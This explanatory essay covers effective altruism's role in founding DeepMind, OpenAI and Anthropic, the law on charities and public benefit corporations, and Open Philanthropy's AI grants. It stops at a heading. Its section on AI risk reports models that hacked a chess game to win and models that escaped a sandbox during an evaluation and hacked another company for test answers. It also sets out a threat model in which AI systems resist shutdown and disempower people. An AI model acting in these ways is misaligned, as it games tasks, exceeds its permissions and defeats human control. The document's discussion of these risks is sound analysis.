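# Effective altruism's influence on AI companies, and AI organisations as charities

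## Background: effective altruism, AI risk and the legal forms of an AI organisation

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and research project that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good for others. It began among philosophers and charity analysts whose main concern was global poverty. From about 2014, part of the movement turned to the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, and its ideas, donors and members later helped shape OpenAI and Anthropic. Both are frontier labs, meaning organisations that train AI systems that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI started in 2015 as a charity, and Anthropic started in 2021 as a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Arguments about EA's role in them therefore repeatedly raise the legal question of what each organisation owes the public and who can enforce that obligation.

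### From famine relief to a movement

Many effective altruists trace their thinking to an argument by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. He wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) while nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter. Singer assumes that suffering and death from such causes are bad, and adds the principle that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant, we ought to do it. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are trivial next to a death. The principle applies regardless of how near the child is or how many other people could help. Singer concludes that a person in a rich country does something wrong by buying clothes to look well dressed when the money could keep a refugee alive. He thinks giving the money away is a duty,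 so calling it "charity" is misleading.

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who worked in finance, looked for the best charities with some colleagues and found little usable data. In 2007 they set up GiveWell to do the research full time, according to *History of effective altruism*, a page on the EA Forum, the movement's own discussion site. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, calculated that if he went on living like a student, he could give enough over his career to cure about 42,000 people of blindness, at roughly £24 each. In November 2009 he launched Giving What We Can with the philosopher William MacAskill and the physician Bernadette Young. Its members pledge a substantial share of their income, usually a tenth. In the first year 64 people joined and pledged $21 million between them.

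In February 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers. The two projects wanted a shared legal parent so they could employ staff, and in December 2011 seventeen people voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). The founders did not intend CEA to have a public presence, but people began using "effective altruism" as a name, first for those involved and then for the whole movement, which CEA now exists to support.

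MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, later defined the term more exactly as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to maximise the good with a given unit of resources, and acting on the findings. "The good" tentatively means wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. Unlike Singer's view, this definition includes no obligation to give anything up. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80% opposed including any sacrifice in the definition. Ordinary members leaned more towards Singer. Of the 1,843 who answered a 2017 survey, 56.5% thought of EA as a duty or obligation, though MacAskill warns that the respondents selected themselves.

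Effective altruism has no creed and no membership roll, so it is often a matter of judgement whether a given donor or company founder belongs to it. It is also small. The researcher David Moss estimated in 2019 that it had about 2,315 highly engaged members, and between 4,700 and 10,000 members in all.

Effective altruism has a large funder in Good Ventures, the foundation run by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Good Ventures joined forces with GiveWell in 2011. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It says it has helped the couple give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its staff choose causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects and how badly), neglectedness (how little philanthropic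 money it already attracts) and tractability (how far more money would help). The neglectedness test favours causes that most donors ignore, such as AI safety in 2015, when Open Philanthropy began to fund it. Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI in 2017.

### Longtermism and the turn to AI

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. MacAskill proposed the word in 2017, but the ideas were older. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in 2003 that an astronomically large number of people might one day live, and Nick Beckstead wrote his 2013 doctoral thesis on the far future. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) drew many effective altruists to AI.

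Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) set out the calculation at the core of the case in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, using deliberately cautious numbers. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, and that ten billion people live in each century. Full survival would mean 10^17 lives over those ten million centuries, so a 0.1% chance of it is worth 10^14, or 100 trillion, expected lives. Suppose also that £1 billion of grants could reduce by 0.001% the chance of an AI catastrophe that leaves humanity's future nearly worthless. The grants would then save a billion expected lives, or one per pound, so a £10,000 donation would do as much good as saving 10,000 people, whereas the best health charities save about four people with the same amount.

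The £1 billion would match the health charities if it lowered the risk by just four in a billion. But nobody can measure a change that small, and the figure of 0.001% is a supposition that no study supports. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, accept that their argument may depend on a controversial assumption about how to treat very small probabilities. Another objection is moral. Some people care about making lives go well but see no value in creating additional ones, so they have much less reason to give extinction special weight. Greaves and colleagues reply that such people should still care about AI, because advanced systems could shape the lives of whoever does exist for a very long time. They name OpenAI as an example of work that aims to give such systems the right values.

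If the chance of an AI catastrophe within a few decades is, say, several per cent, the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act, without any of this arithmetic. Longtermism therefore matters most to people who think the risk is very small.

The effective altruism movement shifted towards long-term causes less than its reputation suggests. In the first EA survey, in 2014, 71% of respondents supported work on global poverty and 54% supported at least one of the far future, AI risk and existential risk (they could choose several). By 2019, 22% of respondents said they had switched to long-term causes since joining. The EA Forum history describes the change in sentiment as slight, and reports that 34.3% of EA funding went to longtermism and existential risk in 2022. Poverty, health and animal welfare still received much of the money.

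A change in career advice probably mattered as much for the AI companies. Early effective altruists often recommended "earning to give", which meant taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. From about 2015 the main organisations played this down. Money looked plentiful because billionaire donors had arrived, but people with the right skills were scarce. AI safety in particular needed technical experts. The organisations now advised people to work on the problem directly.

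### Why AI might be catastrophic

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. In *Loss of control*, updated in 2026, it argues that companies are likely to build AI systems that pursue long-term goals, because a system that can carry out months of work unaided is worth far more than one that only answers questions. It also argues that developers cannot reliably choose those goals, because they train the systems on data and feedback rather than programming their behaviour line by line. It cites some models that hacked the game to declare checkmate after researchers told them to win at chess. It also cites a system trained on a simple video game race with a coin along the route, which learned to chase the coin and kept doing so when the coin lay off the shortest path.

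Almost any long-term goal then gives an AI system reason to avoid shutdown, resist changes to its goals and acquire resources. People would try to stop a system whose goals they disliked, so it would have reason to disempower them first. It might be able to, because a company with one human-level system can run hundreds of millions of copies. Companies may build such systems despite the danger because the rewards for being ahead come quickly and go to the company, while the risks are uncertain and fall mostly on everyone else.

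The early steps have much better support than the later ones. In 2026, AI models undergoing an internal evaluation at OpenAI broke out of their restricted environment without being asked to and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. However, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, noted in May 2026 that no major AI company had reported clear evidence of models trying to undermine human control or seek long-term power. 80,000 Hours replies that such evidence might appear only late, or be hard to detect in more capable systems. That may well be right, but it would also make the last steps hard to test in advance.

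Worry about AI risk spread beyond EA long ago. In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and other prominent people signed a statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. The worry has always had critics, many of them researchers who study the harms AI does now, such as biased automated decisions. They object that speculation about extinction diverts money and attention from people AI is already hurting. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument and describe EA as a heavy influence on the AI safety field. In their analysis of 6,442 conference papers, more than four-fifths of collaborations were within either the safety camp or the ethics camp. The analysis does not measure how much of this separation is due to EA.

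### Three legal forms

Three legal forms matter here for someone who wants to build AI for the public good in the United States. A charity, or 501(c)(3) organisation (after the section of the tax code), is a nonprofit that is exempt from income tax, must serve a public purpose and may not distribute profits to insiders. An ordinary company exists to make money for its owners. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The table follows Delaware law for the two kinds of company because OpenAI and Anthropic are registered there.

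| | Charity | Ordinary company | Public benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | Nobody; it has no shareholders | Shareholders | Shareholders |
| Whom or what must directors serve? | The charity's stated purpose | The company and its shareholders | A balance of shareholders, people whom the company's conduct affects, and the stated public benefit |
| Who can sue to enforce that duty? | Chiefly the state attorney general | Shareholders, with no minimum holding | Shareholders who together hold 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less |
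| Can investors profit? | No; it has no shares to sell them | Yes | Yes |

A charity's stated purpose is legally binding, unlike a company's slogan. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, describes OpenAI's founding as in effect a contract with California and Delaware, in which it received the benefits of nonprofit status, such as tax exemption, in return for pursuing its mission. The attorneys general of those states are responsible for enforcing this obligation, though Frazier doubts they have the resources. Donors and members of the public usually cannot enforce it. A charity can pay salaries and own a company, so an organisation can combine the two forms, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it placed a for-profit arm with capped investor returns under its nonprofit.

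Directors of an ordinary company have traditionally had a duty to maximise value for stockholders, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013). Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in August 2013 to give directors more discretion. The Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024) lists the three interests that PBC directors must balance, without ranking them. Unlike a charity's board, which must put the mission first, a PBC's board may weigh the mission against profit and choose profit.

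The intended beneficiaries have little recourse if it does. Under the Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2018), directors owe no duty to people merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can enforce the balance, and the Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) sets the minimum stake, which is 2% of the shares in a private company. If the company is worth $100 billion, that is a holding of $2 billion. Once the same company lists on a stock exchange, $2 million of shares is enough. A PBC must also report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years. Its charter or bylaws may require it to publish those reports or to use an outside standard, but the Delaware Code requires neither.

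People who make money from a company can still give it to charity later, often through a donor-advised fund. This is an account at a charity. The donor irrevocably gives assets, including company shares, to the account and then recommends where the money goes. The donor can claim a tax deduction in the year of the gift. US law sets no deadline for the fund to pass the money on to charities that will use it.

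### Timeline

- **2010:** Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found the AI company DeepMind in London.
- **January 2014:** Google buys DeepMind.
- **December 2015:** Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others launch OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- **2017:** Open Philanthropy makes a grant to OpenAI.
- **2019:** OpenAI sets up its capped-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP.
- **2021:** Former OpenAI staff, among them Dario and Daniela Amodei, found Anthropic.
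- **April 2023:** Google merges DeepMind with its own Brain research team to form Google DeepMind.
- **September 2023:** Anthropic announces its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can elect company directors.
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses Altman as chief executive, and he returns within days.
- **Late 2024:** Altman explores removing the nonprofit's oversight of OpenAI's business, as Frazier recounts.
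- **May 2025:** OpenAI announces that the nonprofit will keep control and that the for-profit arm will become a PBC.
- **October 2025:** OpenAI completes its recapitalisation, which replaces the profit caps with ordinary shares.
- **2026:** Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI goes to trial.
- **November 2026:** Anthropic lists its shares on the stock market.

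## What counts as influence, tested on the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

When people say that effective altruism shaped an AI company, they may mean that its founders had read the same books as effective altruists, that some of its staff belonged to the movement, that the movement's donors partly funded it, or that a member of the movement had a vote on its board. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a donor can give millions and have no say in how the company is run, and a book can change a founder's mind without the author knowing.

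Effective altruism influenced an AI company if something from the movement changed the outcome of a decision there. Ties alone should not count as influence. Influence can come through four channels: ideas, people, money and formal power.

Ideas change what the people in charge believe, for example that a very capable AI might escape human control. Their influence is hard to trace because readers forget where they read an argument. People bring the movement's priorities with them when they found or join a company, although an effective altruist who writes code to someone else's plan may change nothing. Donations and investments are well documented, but they give the donor or investor little say unless a contract grants it. Formal power is a legal right to decide or block something, such as a board seat or a contractual veto. It is usually the easiest kind of influence to verify, and it works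 even when colleagues disagree.

The second half of the definition is the counterfactual test, which compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Effective altruists apply it to their own careers. *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of Hao's book on OpenAI (2025), describes a 2013 paper in which MacAskill compared a graduate who works for a charity with one who gets rich and donates. He supposed that the donor could fund two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective, and so do twenty units of good to the charity worker's one. He also supposed that half of the charity worker's one unit would have happened anyway, which means the donor does forty times as much good. Hao calls the numbers arbitrary, and they are, but the discount for what would have happened anyway is reasonable, and it applies just as well to the movement's effect on AI companies. An investor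 who provides a tenth of a funding round that others were eager to fill has changed very little, whereas one who invests first, when nobody else will, may have made the company possible.

Nobody can rerun history, so applying the test usually means judging whether a substitute was available. Similarities between the movement and a company can also mislead, because both may have taken an idea from the same earlier writer without affecting each other.

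### Effective altruists and their neighbours

Several groups were thinking about advanced AI before most effective altruists were. Transhumanists want technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Their best-known forecaster, Ray Kurzweil, has repeatedly predicted that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can. According to the book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he also predicts that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, an event he calls the Singularity. This hope about where technology is going includes no duty to help strangers and no method for comparing charities.

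The rationalists are a community that formed around the blog LessWrong and uses probability theory and research on cognitive biases to try to reason better. Its central writer was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher in California. He argued that powerful AI would not turn out well by default and that people had to work to make it safe. His organisation was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Spectator's *The end is nigh* describes him as a key thinker behind effective altruism, so in this case the movement took ideas from the rationalists. Many people belong to both groups, but being a rationalist doesn't require giving anything away.

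Other people work on AI safety without identifying with either group. One example is Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Years before GiveWell existed, he was preoccupied with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. TIME reports that he has thought about its arrival and risks for more than two decades.

Critics sometimes group transhumanists, rationalists and effective altruists together under the acronym TESCREAL. Globaia, an organisation whose website maps these movements, lists both Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, as figures of rationalism. But the two men wanted nearly opposite things. Tallinn feared that AGI would kill everyone. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Thiel said in 2009 that his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to come.

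A phone call in May 2011 shows how far apart the groups could be. Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell, was evaluating SIAI and called Tallinn, who supported it. Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic ten years later, joined the call. In the transcript, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited together, Tallinn puts the chance of dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits" and compares the work to defusing a bomb. He credits SIAI above all with pointing out the problem, since it was the first group to alert him to it.

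Karnofsky thought that designing safety tools so early was like designing Facebook before the internet was in use, and that people who know nothing about bombs should direct their energy elsewhere. Amodei doubted the whole framework and thought it most likely that SIAI's concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI "just won't apply at all to what actually happens". The concern about AI came before effective altruism's acceptance of it. In 2011, the best-known charity evaluator in what became the movement was sceptical about the most prominent organisation working on AI risk, and so was a future founder of Anthropic.

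Tallinn is harder to classify. In an interview with Edge, he said he came to AI risk in 2009 through Yudkowsky's writings. But he called himself a "convinced consequentialist", someone who judges actions by their outcomes, and said he chose existential risk over inequality or global warming because he expected to have more marginal impact there. Effective altruists choose causes in much the same way. Whether he counts as one depends on whether the test is how he reasons or where he learned to reason that way.

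### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman officially founded DeepMind on 15 November 2010, about a year before effective altruism had a name. Hassabis had begun preparing much earlier. Charles Matthews, a Go player who knew him at Cambridge, told Hodson that Hassabis, at 20, was already working out what had to be in place before he could go into AI. Hassabis then ran a games company and took a doctorate in neuroscience.

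Hassabis lacked money. In August 2010 he spoke at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference where other talks included "AI against Aging". Hodson reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Thiel, who funded the event. The approach worked, and DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. The Spectator adds that Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders to their first funder.

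The help DeepMind received from people around the Summit passes the counterfactual test reasonably well, but it came from transhumanists, rationalists and an investor who wanted AGI sooner, not from effective altruists. Few investors would have backed a company that openly aimed at AGI in 2010, and these people were willing to. Without them, DeepMind might have started later or smaller, but Hassabis had planned it for so long that it would be a stretch to say it would never have started.

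The founders were also thinking about safety. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg called AI the "number 1 risk for this century", according to NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*. TIME reports that in the same interview he gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, an estimate he had first made about a decade earlier. He was talking to the rationalists, but his views did not come from effective altruism.

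Tallinn's investment is effective altruism's closest link to DeepMind, but people often overstate it. When a forum post said that he and Thiel had funded DeepMind, he replied, in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, that he had not taken part in the first round. His fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1%. Hodson reports that Google paid $600 million for DeepMind in January 2014, which would make that stake worth about $6 million. Tallinn was also a director of DeepMind, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn*, so he had a formal vote.

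Tallinn told a reporter that he invested to "displace money that doesn't care", according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). Whether he did so depends on what would have happened without him. If a company raises a fixed sum, each dollar from Tallinn keeps out a dollar from someone indifferent to safety, and the company grows no faster. If it raises more because he invests, he speeds up the technology he fears. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened in a given round. After putting more than $100 million into more than 100 startups, Tallinn himself concluded that he had failed.

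### The ethics board and the bid for independence

DeepMind's sale to Google tested whether concern about safety could become formal power. Google agreed to set up a safety and ethics board as part of the deal. Writing five years later, Hodson drew on 25 sources, most of them anonymous, and found that the two companies had also signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. A person familiar with the transaction said it gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. Another source said all three founders sat on the board. The companies never published the members' names, and DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

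If the sources are accurate, this was an unusually strong right for a company to keep after selling itself. But it applied to a technology that did not yet exist, so it gave DeepMind no control over its everyday business. In November 2018 Google moved DeepMind's health division into its own new health unit, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had set up a separate panel of outsiders to review the division's work. One member, Mike Bracken, had resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight. The panel's chair disagreed, arguing that its members could speak more freely than company directors.

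DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those nonprofits use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). They reasoned that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. Google said no, and DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that the talks were over. The Verge's summary of the Wall Street Journal's report notes that Google was covering DeepMind's large losses. Hodson puts the loss for 2017 alone at £282 million. Singh adds that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would now review DeepMind's work. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its own AI team.

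The DeepMind founders' worries about control probably changed the terms of the 2014 sale to Google, since a buyer would hardly have offered an ethics board unasked. It is much less clear whether those worries changed anything Google did later, as there is no publicly known case of the board overruling Google. Effective altruism caused none of this, but the episode helps explain why the people who started OpenAI in 2015 assumed that Google would control whatever DeepMind built.

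### The people and ideas behind OpenAI

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the messages, which became public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's blog posts.

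The fear of AI in these emails had public sources. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had appeared the year before. One commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives*, the LessWrong version of the same page, writes that Altman and Musk had both read it and that both met Bostrom at least once in 2015, though a forum comment is weak evidence for the meetings. The evidence for Yudkowsky's influence is stronger. According to The Spectator, Altman himself later credited him as "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman had no obvious reason to flatter Yudkowsky, who thinks companies like OpenAI may kill everyone, although founders can be generous in hindsight.

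The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn had co-founded with the physicist Max Tegmark and others, had also made the subject respectable among AI researchers with a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. More than 8,000 people signed the open letter that followed, which called for safe and beneficial AI and came with a research agenda. Musk gave the institute $10 million that year, as Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* reports.

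In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) attributes successes like this to an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their field works and want the same policies. Such a network tends to persuade when an issue is new, uncertain and prominent, and when its members can reach decision-makers before the terms of the debate are fixed. Its case is also stronger if it has respected data and is more united than its opponents. Most of these conditions held in 2015, although there was very little data on superintelligence. Belfield worked at a Cambridge centre that Tallinn had also co-founded, so he is describing allies. But the community he credits is a broad group of AI researchers, engineers, students and campaigners, most of whom did not need effective altruism to make them worry about their own field.

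The founders' other great fear was DeepMind. On the day of the launch, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI, and proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". When he was asked that April about Mark Zuckerberg's remark that such fears were hysterical, he replied that OpenAI existed to ensure that no one company or person controlled the power of AI.

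This suggests that the founders took their view of the danger from writers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky but chose a different response. They wanted to spread AI widely, as an extension of "individual human wills" in the words of Musk's draft announcement, so that many AI systems of similar strength could keep a bad actor in check. Some people who worried about superintelligence thought this was dangerous. Three weeks after the launch, someone whose name is redacted in the archive sent Musk a post from Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with rationalists and effective altruists, about whether AI should be open at all.

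Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, accurately summed up the objection to publishing everything. If AI improves very suddenly, and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. Sutskever agreed that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but wrote that sharing was the right strategy for recruitment in the meantime. Musk answered "Yup". The people in charge accepted part of the argument within a couple of hours, but there is no sign that it changed what they did that year.

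### How much of it was effective altruism?

Effective altruism had very little direct influence on OpenAI's founding in 2015. The money came mainly from Musk, who told his colleagues to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not. He contributed about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, according to *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026). In the published emails from 2015, the founders discuss Google, pay, publicity and safety, but never mention effective altruism.

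In his June 2015 email, Altman suggested that five people should govern the lab: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. The email later became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit (The Verge, 2026). Moskovitz was by then the largest donor in effective altruism, and a seat would have given him a vote on how to use the technology. But Altman may just have been listing rich people in technology who gave money away, since three of the five were known for that. By November the plan had changed to a board of Altman, Musk and Sutskever, with two outsiders to be added later.

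If effective altruism had never existed, OpenAI would probably still have started at about the same time with much the same mission. Bostrom was writing about humanity's long-term future before the movement began, Yudkowsky had his own institute and readers, and Musk would still have been rich and afraid of Google. But the decision to start OpenAI might well have gone differently if Bostrom and Yudkowsky had never written about AI, going by Altman's own account of Yudkowsky's part in it. The movement and the company looked alike from the start because both drew on the same few writers. Effective altruists may have helped to spread those writers' arguments, so the movement had some influence, but nobody has shown that it was large.

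Hao describes many of the safety staff OpenAI later hired as early adherents of effective altruism. She says people on online forums for effective altruism and AI safety encouraged others to take jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind to steer them. She writes that many people from the same growing community joined Anthropic after 2021. She also treats AI safety as broader than effective altruism, including other groups that feared catastrophe for their own reasons, so a job as a safety researcher is poor evidence that someone is an effective altruist.

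The table applies the four channels to all three companies. "Documented" means people or organisations clearly identified with effective altruism acted through the channel. "Disputed" means someone did, but whether the movement deserves the credit is arguable. "Absent" means there is no good evidence of it.

| Channel | DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Absent at the founding: Hassabis's and Legg's aims were older than the movement | Disputed: the founders and the movement drew on the same writers | Disputed: Amodei discussed AI risk with Karnofsky in 2011, but the founders' concern had other sources too |
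| People | Absent among the founders | Absent among the leading founders in 2015; documented later among safety staff | Documented: many recruits came from the movement and the AI safety community around it |
| Money | Disputed: Tallinn's fund held about 1% | Absent in 2015; documented from 2017, with Open Philanthropy's grant | Documented: Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors |
| Formal power | Disputed: Tallinn was a director, but the founders negotiated the ethics board | Absent in 2015; documented from 2017, when the grant brought a board seat | Disputed: some trustees with a say over the board came from effective altruist organisations, but did not represent the movement |

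## AI safety as a charitable cause, and the grant that bought a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, the funder's executive director, joined OpenAI's board. Five years earlier he had advised donors not to give to the best-known organisation working on AI risk. He reached both decisions by treating AI as a charitable cause like any other and asking where a donation would do the most good. That approach suits malaria better than AI, mostly because donors can count malaria deaths and because an AI organisation is more likely than a malaria charity to worsen the problem it was funded to solve.

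### A good cause with a weak charity

GiveWell and Open Philanthropy judge a cause separately from the organisations that work on it. The cause should be important, neglected and tractable. An organisation should be competent and have room for more funding, meaning that extra money would let it do useful work it could not otherwise do. An excellent charity may have no such room if a billionaire already funds it. A cause can also be judged promising even when every organisation working on it is judged poor.

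Karnofsky took roughly that view of AI from the start. In a post for GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. But he did not think the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, later renamed MIRI, was a strong opportunity for donors. The next year he asked its staff to list everything they were doing. The first item in Karnofsky's (2011) notes on the interview is a plan for a panel of experts to make sense of the research on topics such as diet.

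The Singularity Institute wanted to work out how to give a superintelligent AI "Friendly" goals, meaning goals compatible with what humans want, before anyone built such an AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that nobody could test the theory in advance. He put the chance of a catastrophe above 90% if the Institute switched on such an AI, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent people had checked the argument that it was Friendly, because complex plans usually fail without feedback and one small error would be enough to cause disaster.

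He also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer design. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky called software like this a tool, as opposed to an agent, which would choose an action and carry it out. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, and thought the Institute was increasing the danger by assuming it had to be an agent. He saw an over 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

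Karnofsky also criticised the organisation itself. It had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, 22% of that year's budget. Its supporters cited Thiel and Kurzweil as impressive backers, but Karnofsky suspected from hearing them speak that both disagreed with its arguments. It had set few goals that anyone could check, apart from basic ones such as designing a new website. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, read a draft of the critique and replied that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had never answered clearly in writing.

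Some supporters argued that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation because the stakes were so high. Karnofsky rejected this as a form of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so large that handing it over seems worthwhile even if he is almost certainly lying. He noted that Yudkowsky rejected the argument too. Karnofsky suggested that a donor who cared about human extinction could instead put the money in a donor-advised fund with "existential risk" in its name and wait for a better organisation. He thought this would probably help the Institute's mission more than a donation, because it gave the Institute a reason to improve.

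Karnofsky's point about tools has held up worst, because companies have strong commercial reasons to build agents, as 80,000 Hours later argued. He had already heard a version of this objection, that people might build agents to beat their rivals, and answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore Friendliness theory. That is a fair reply to the Institute, but it does not reduce the danger from agents. His complaint about untested theory holds up much better, and it helps explain why he later preferred to fund a lab that ran experiments.

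### Karnofsky changes his mind

GiveWell gave AI the same short review it gave any unfamiliar cause. Its *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* says that staff worked on it for a fixed time and did not vet it to their usual standard. By early 2016, Open Philanthropy was ready to commit to the cause. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky rated it extremely high on importance, high on neglectedness and "reasonable" on tractability. He announced a bigger bet on it that year than on any other focus area, though not necessarily in money.

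In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, a post on Open Philanthropy's blog, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had once guessed AI experts had good reasons for being unconcerned about AI risk but hadn't bothered to explain them. His own distinction between tools and agents seemed likely to be one of those reasons. He gave up this guess after getting to know researchers in the field, seeing how they received Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and hearing reports from the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. He had once seen AI risk as "a strange preoccupation of the EA community", but now thought the community had spotted an important issue early.

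He had not accepted the Singularity Institute's arguments about Friendliness theory. He changed his mind mostly because of evidence about other experts, which is reasonable for an outsider to rely on, but it also made his view of the field depend a good deal on whom he knew in it.

### Trying to rank AI charities

From 2016 to 2021, a forum writer who posts as Larks tried to evaluate AI safety organisations the way GiveWell evaluates health charities. He had worked in institutional investment, and his yearly posts, most of them called "AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison", read a little like a stock analyst's reports. The first, *2017 ai risk literature review and charity*, compared the papers each organisation had produced in 2016 with its budget. He asked how much each paper added, and whether researchers who did not care about safety would have written it anyway.

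MIRI did well on the second test. It had spent about $1.75 million that year, and Larks admired its paper on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. He thought hardly anyone outside MIRI would have done such work. Room for more funding was harder to judge, because none of the organisations he consulted suggested that it didn't want more donations. In later years he compared each group's reserves with its planned spending, and gave less weight to appeals from groups that wanted reserves of much more than 18 months' spending.

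Larks openly acknowledged the main weakness, which was that nobody can measure how much a paper changes the risk of an AI catastrophe. GiveWell, by contrast, can estimate the years of life that a health charity adds, and an investor can look at profits. Papers are a poor substitute for such measures because they favour groups that publish over groups that persuade people, and they cannot be used to judge secret research. MIRI later stopped publishing most of its work because it feared that some of it could help people build dangerous AI. Donors could then trust the researchers and risk funding people who did little, or refuse and give them a reason to publish work they thought unsafe. In a later review, Larks admitted that he had "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science". The series has since stopped, and a successor, *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*,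 is not mainly meant to direct donations.

Independent criticism was also scarce. Open Philanthropy supplied so much of the funding for AI safety that almost everyone qualified to judge its choices had received a grant from it or might want one.

A lab like OpenAI raises a worse problem, because it may do harm as well as good. A disappointing malaria charity mostly wastes its donors' money, whereas a lab that builds more capable AI may bring the catastrophe closer. Donors can use importance, neglectedness and tractability to judge how much is at stake and how far money could change things, but a large change can be for the worse. Room for more funding can even mislead donors, since a lab that would make excellent use of extra money may be the lab that the money speeds up most. To account for this, Larks marked down safety research that also made AI more capable. That adjustment is manageable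 for a small research group, but most of OpenAI's work was meant to make AI more capable.

### The argument for the OpenAI grant

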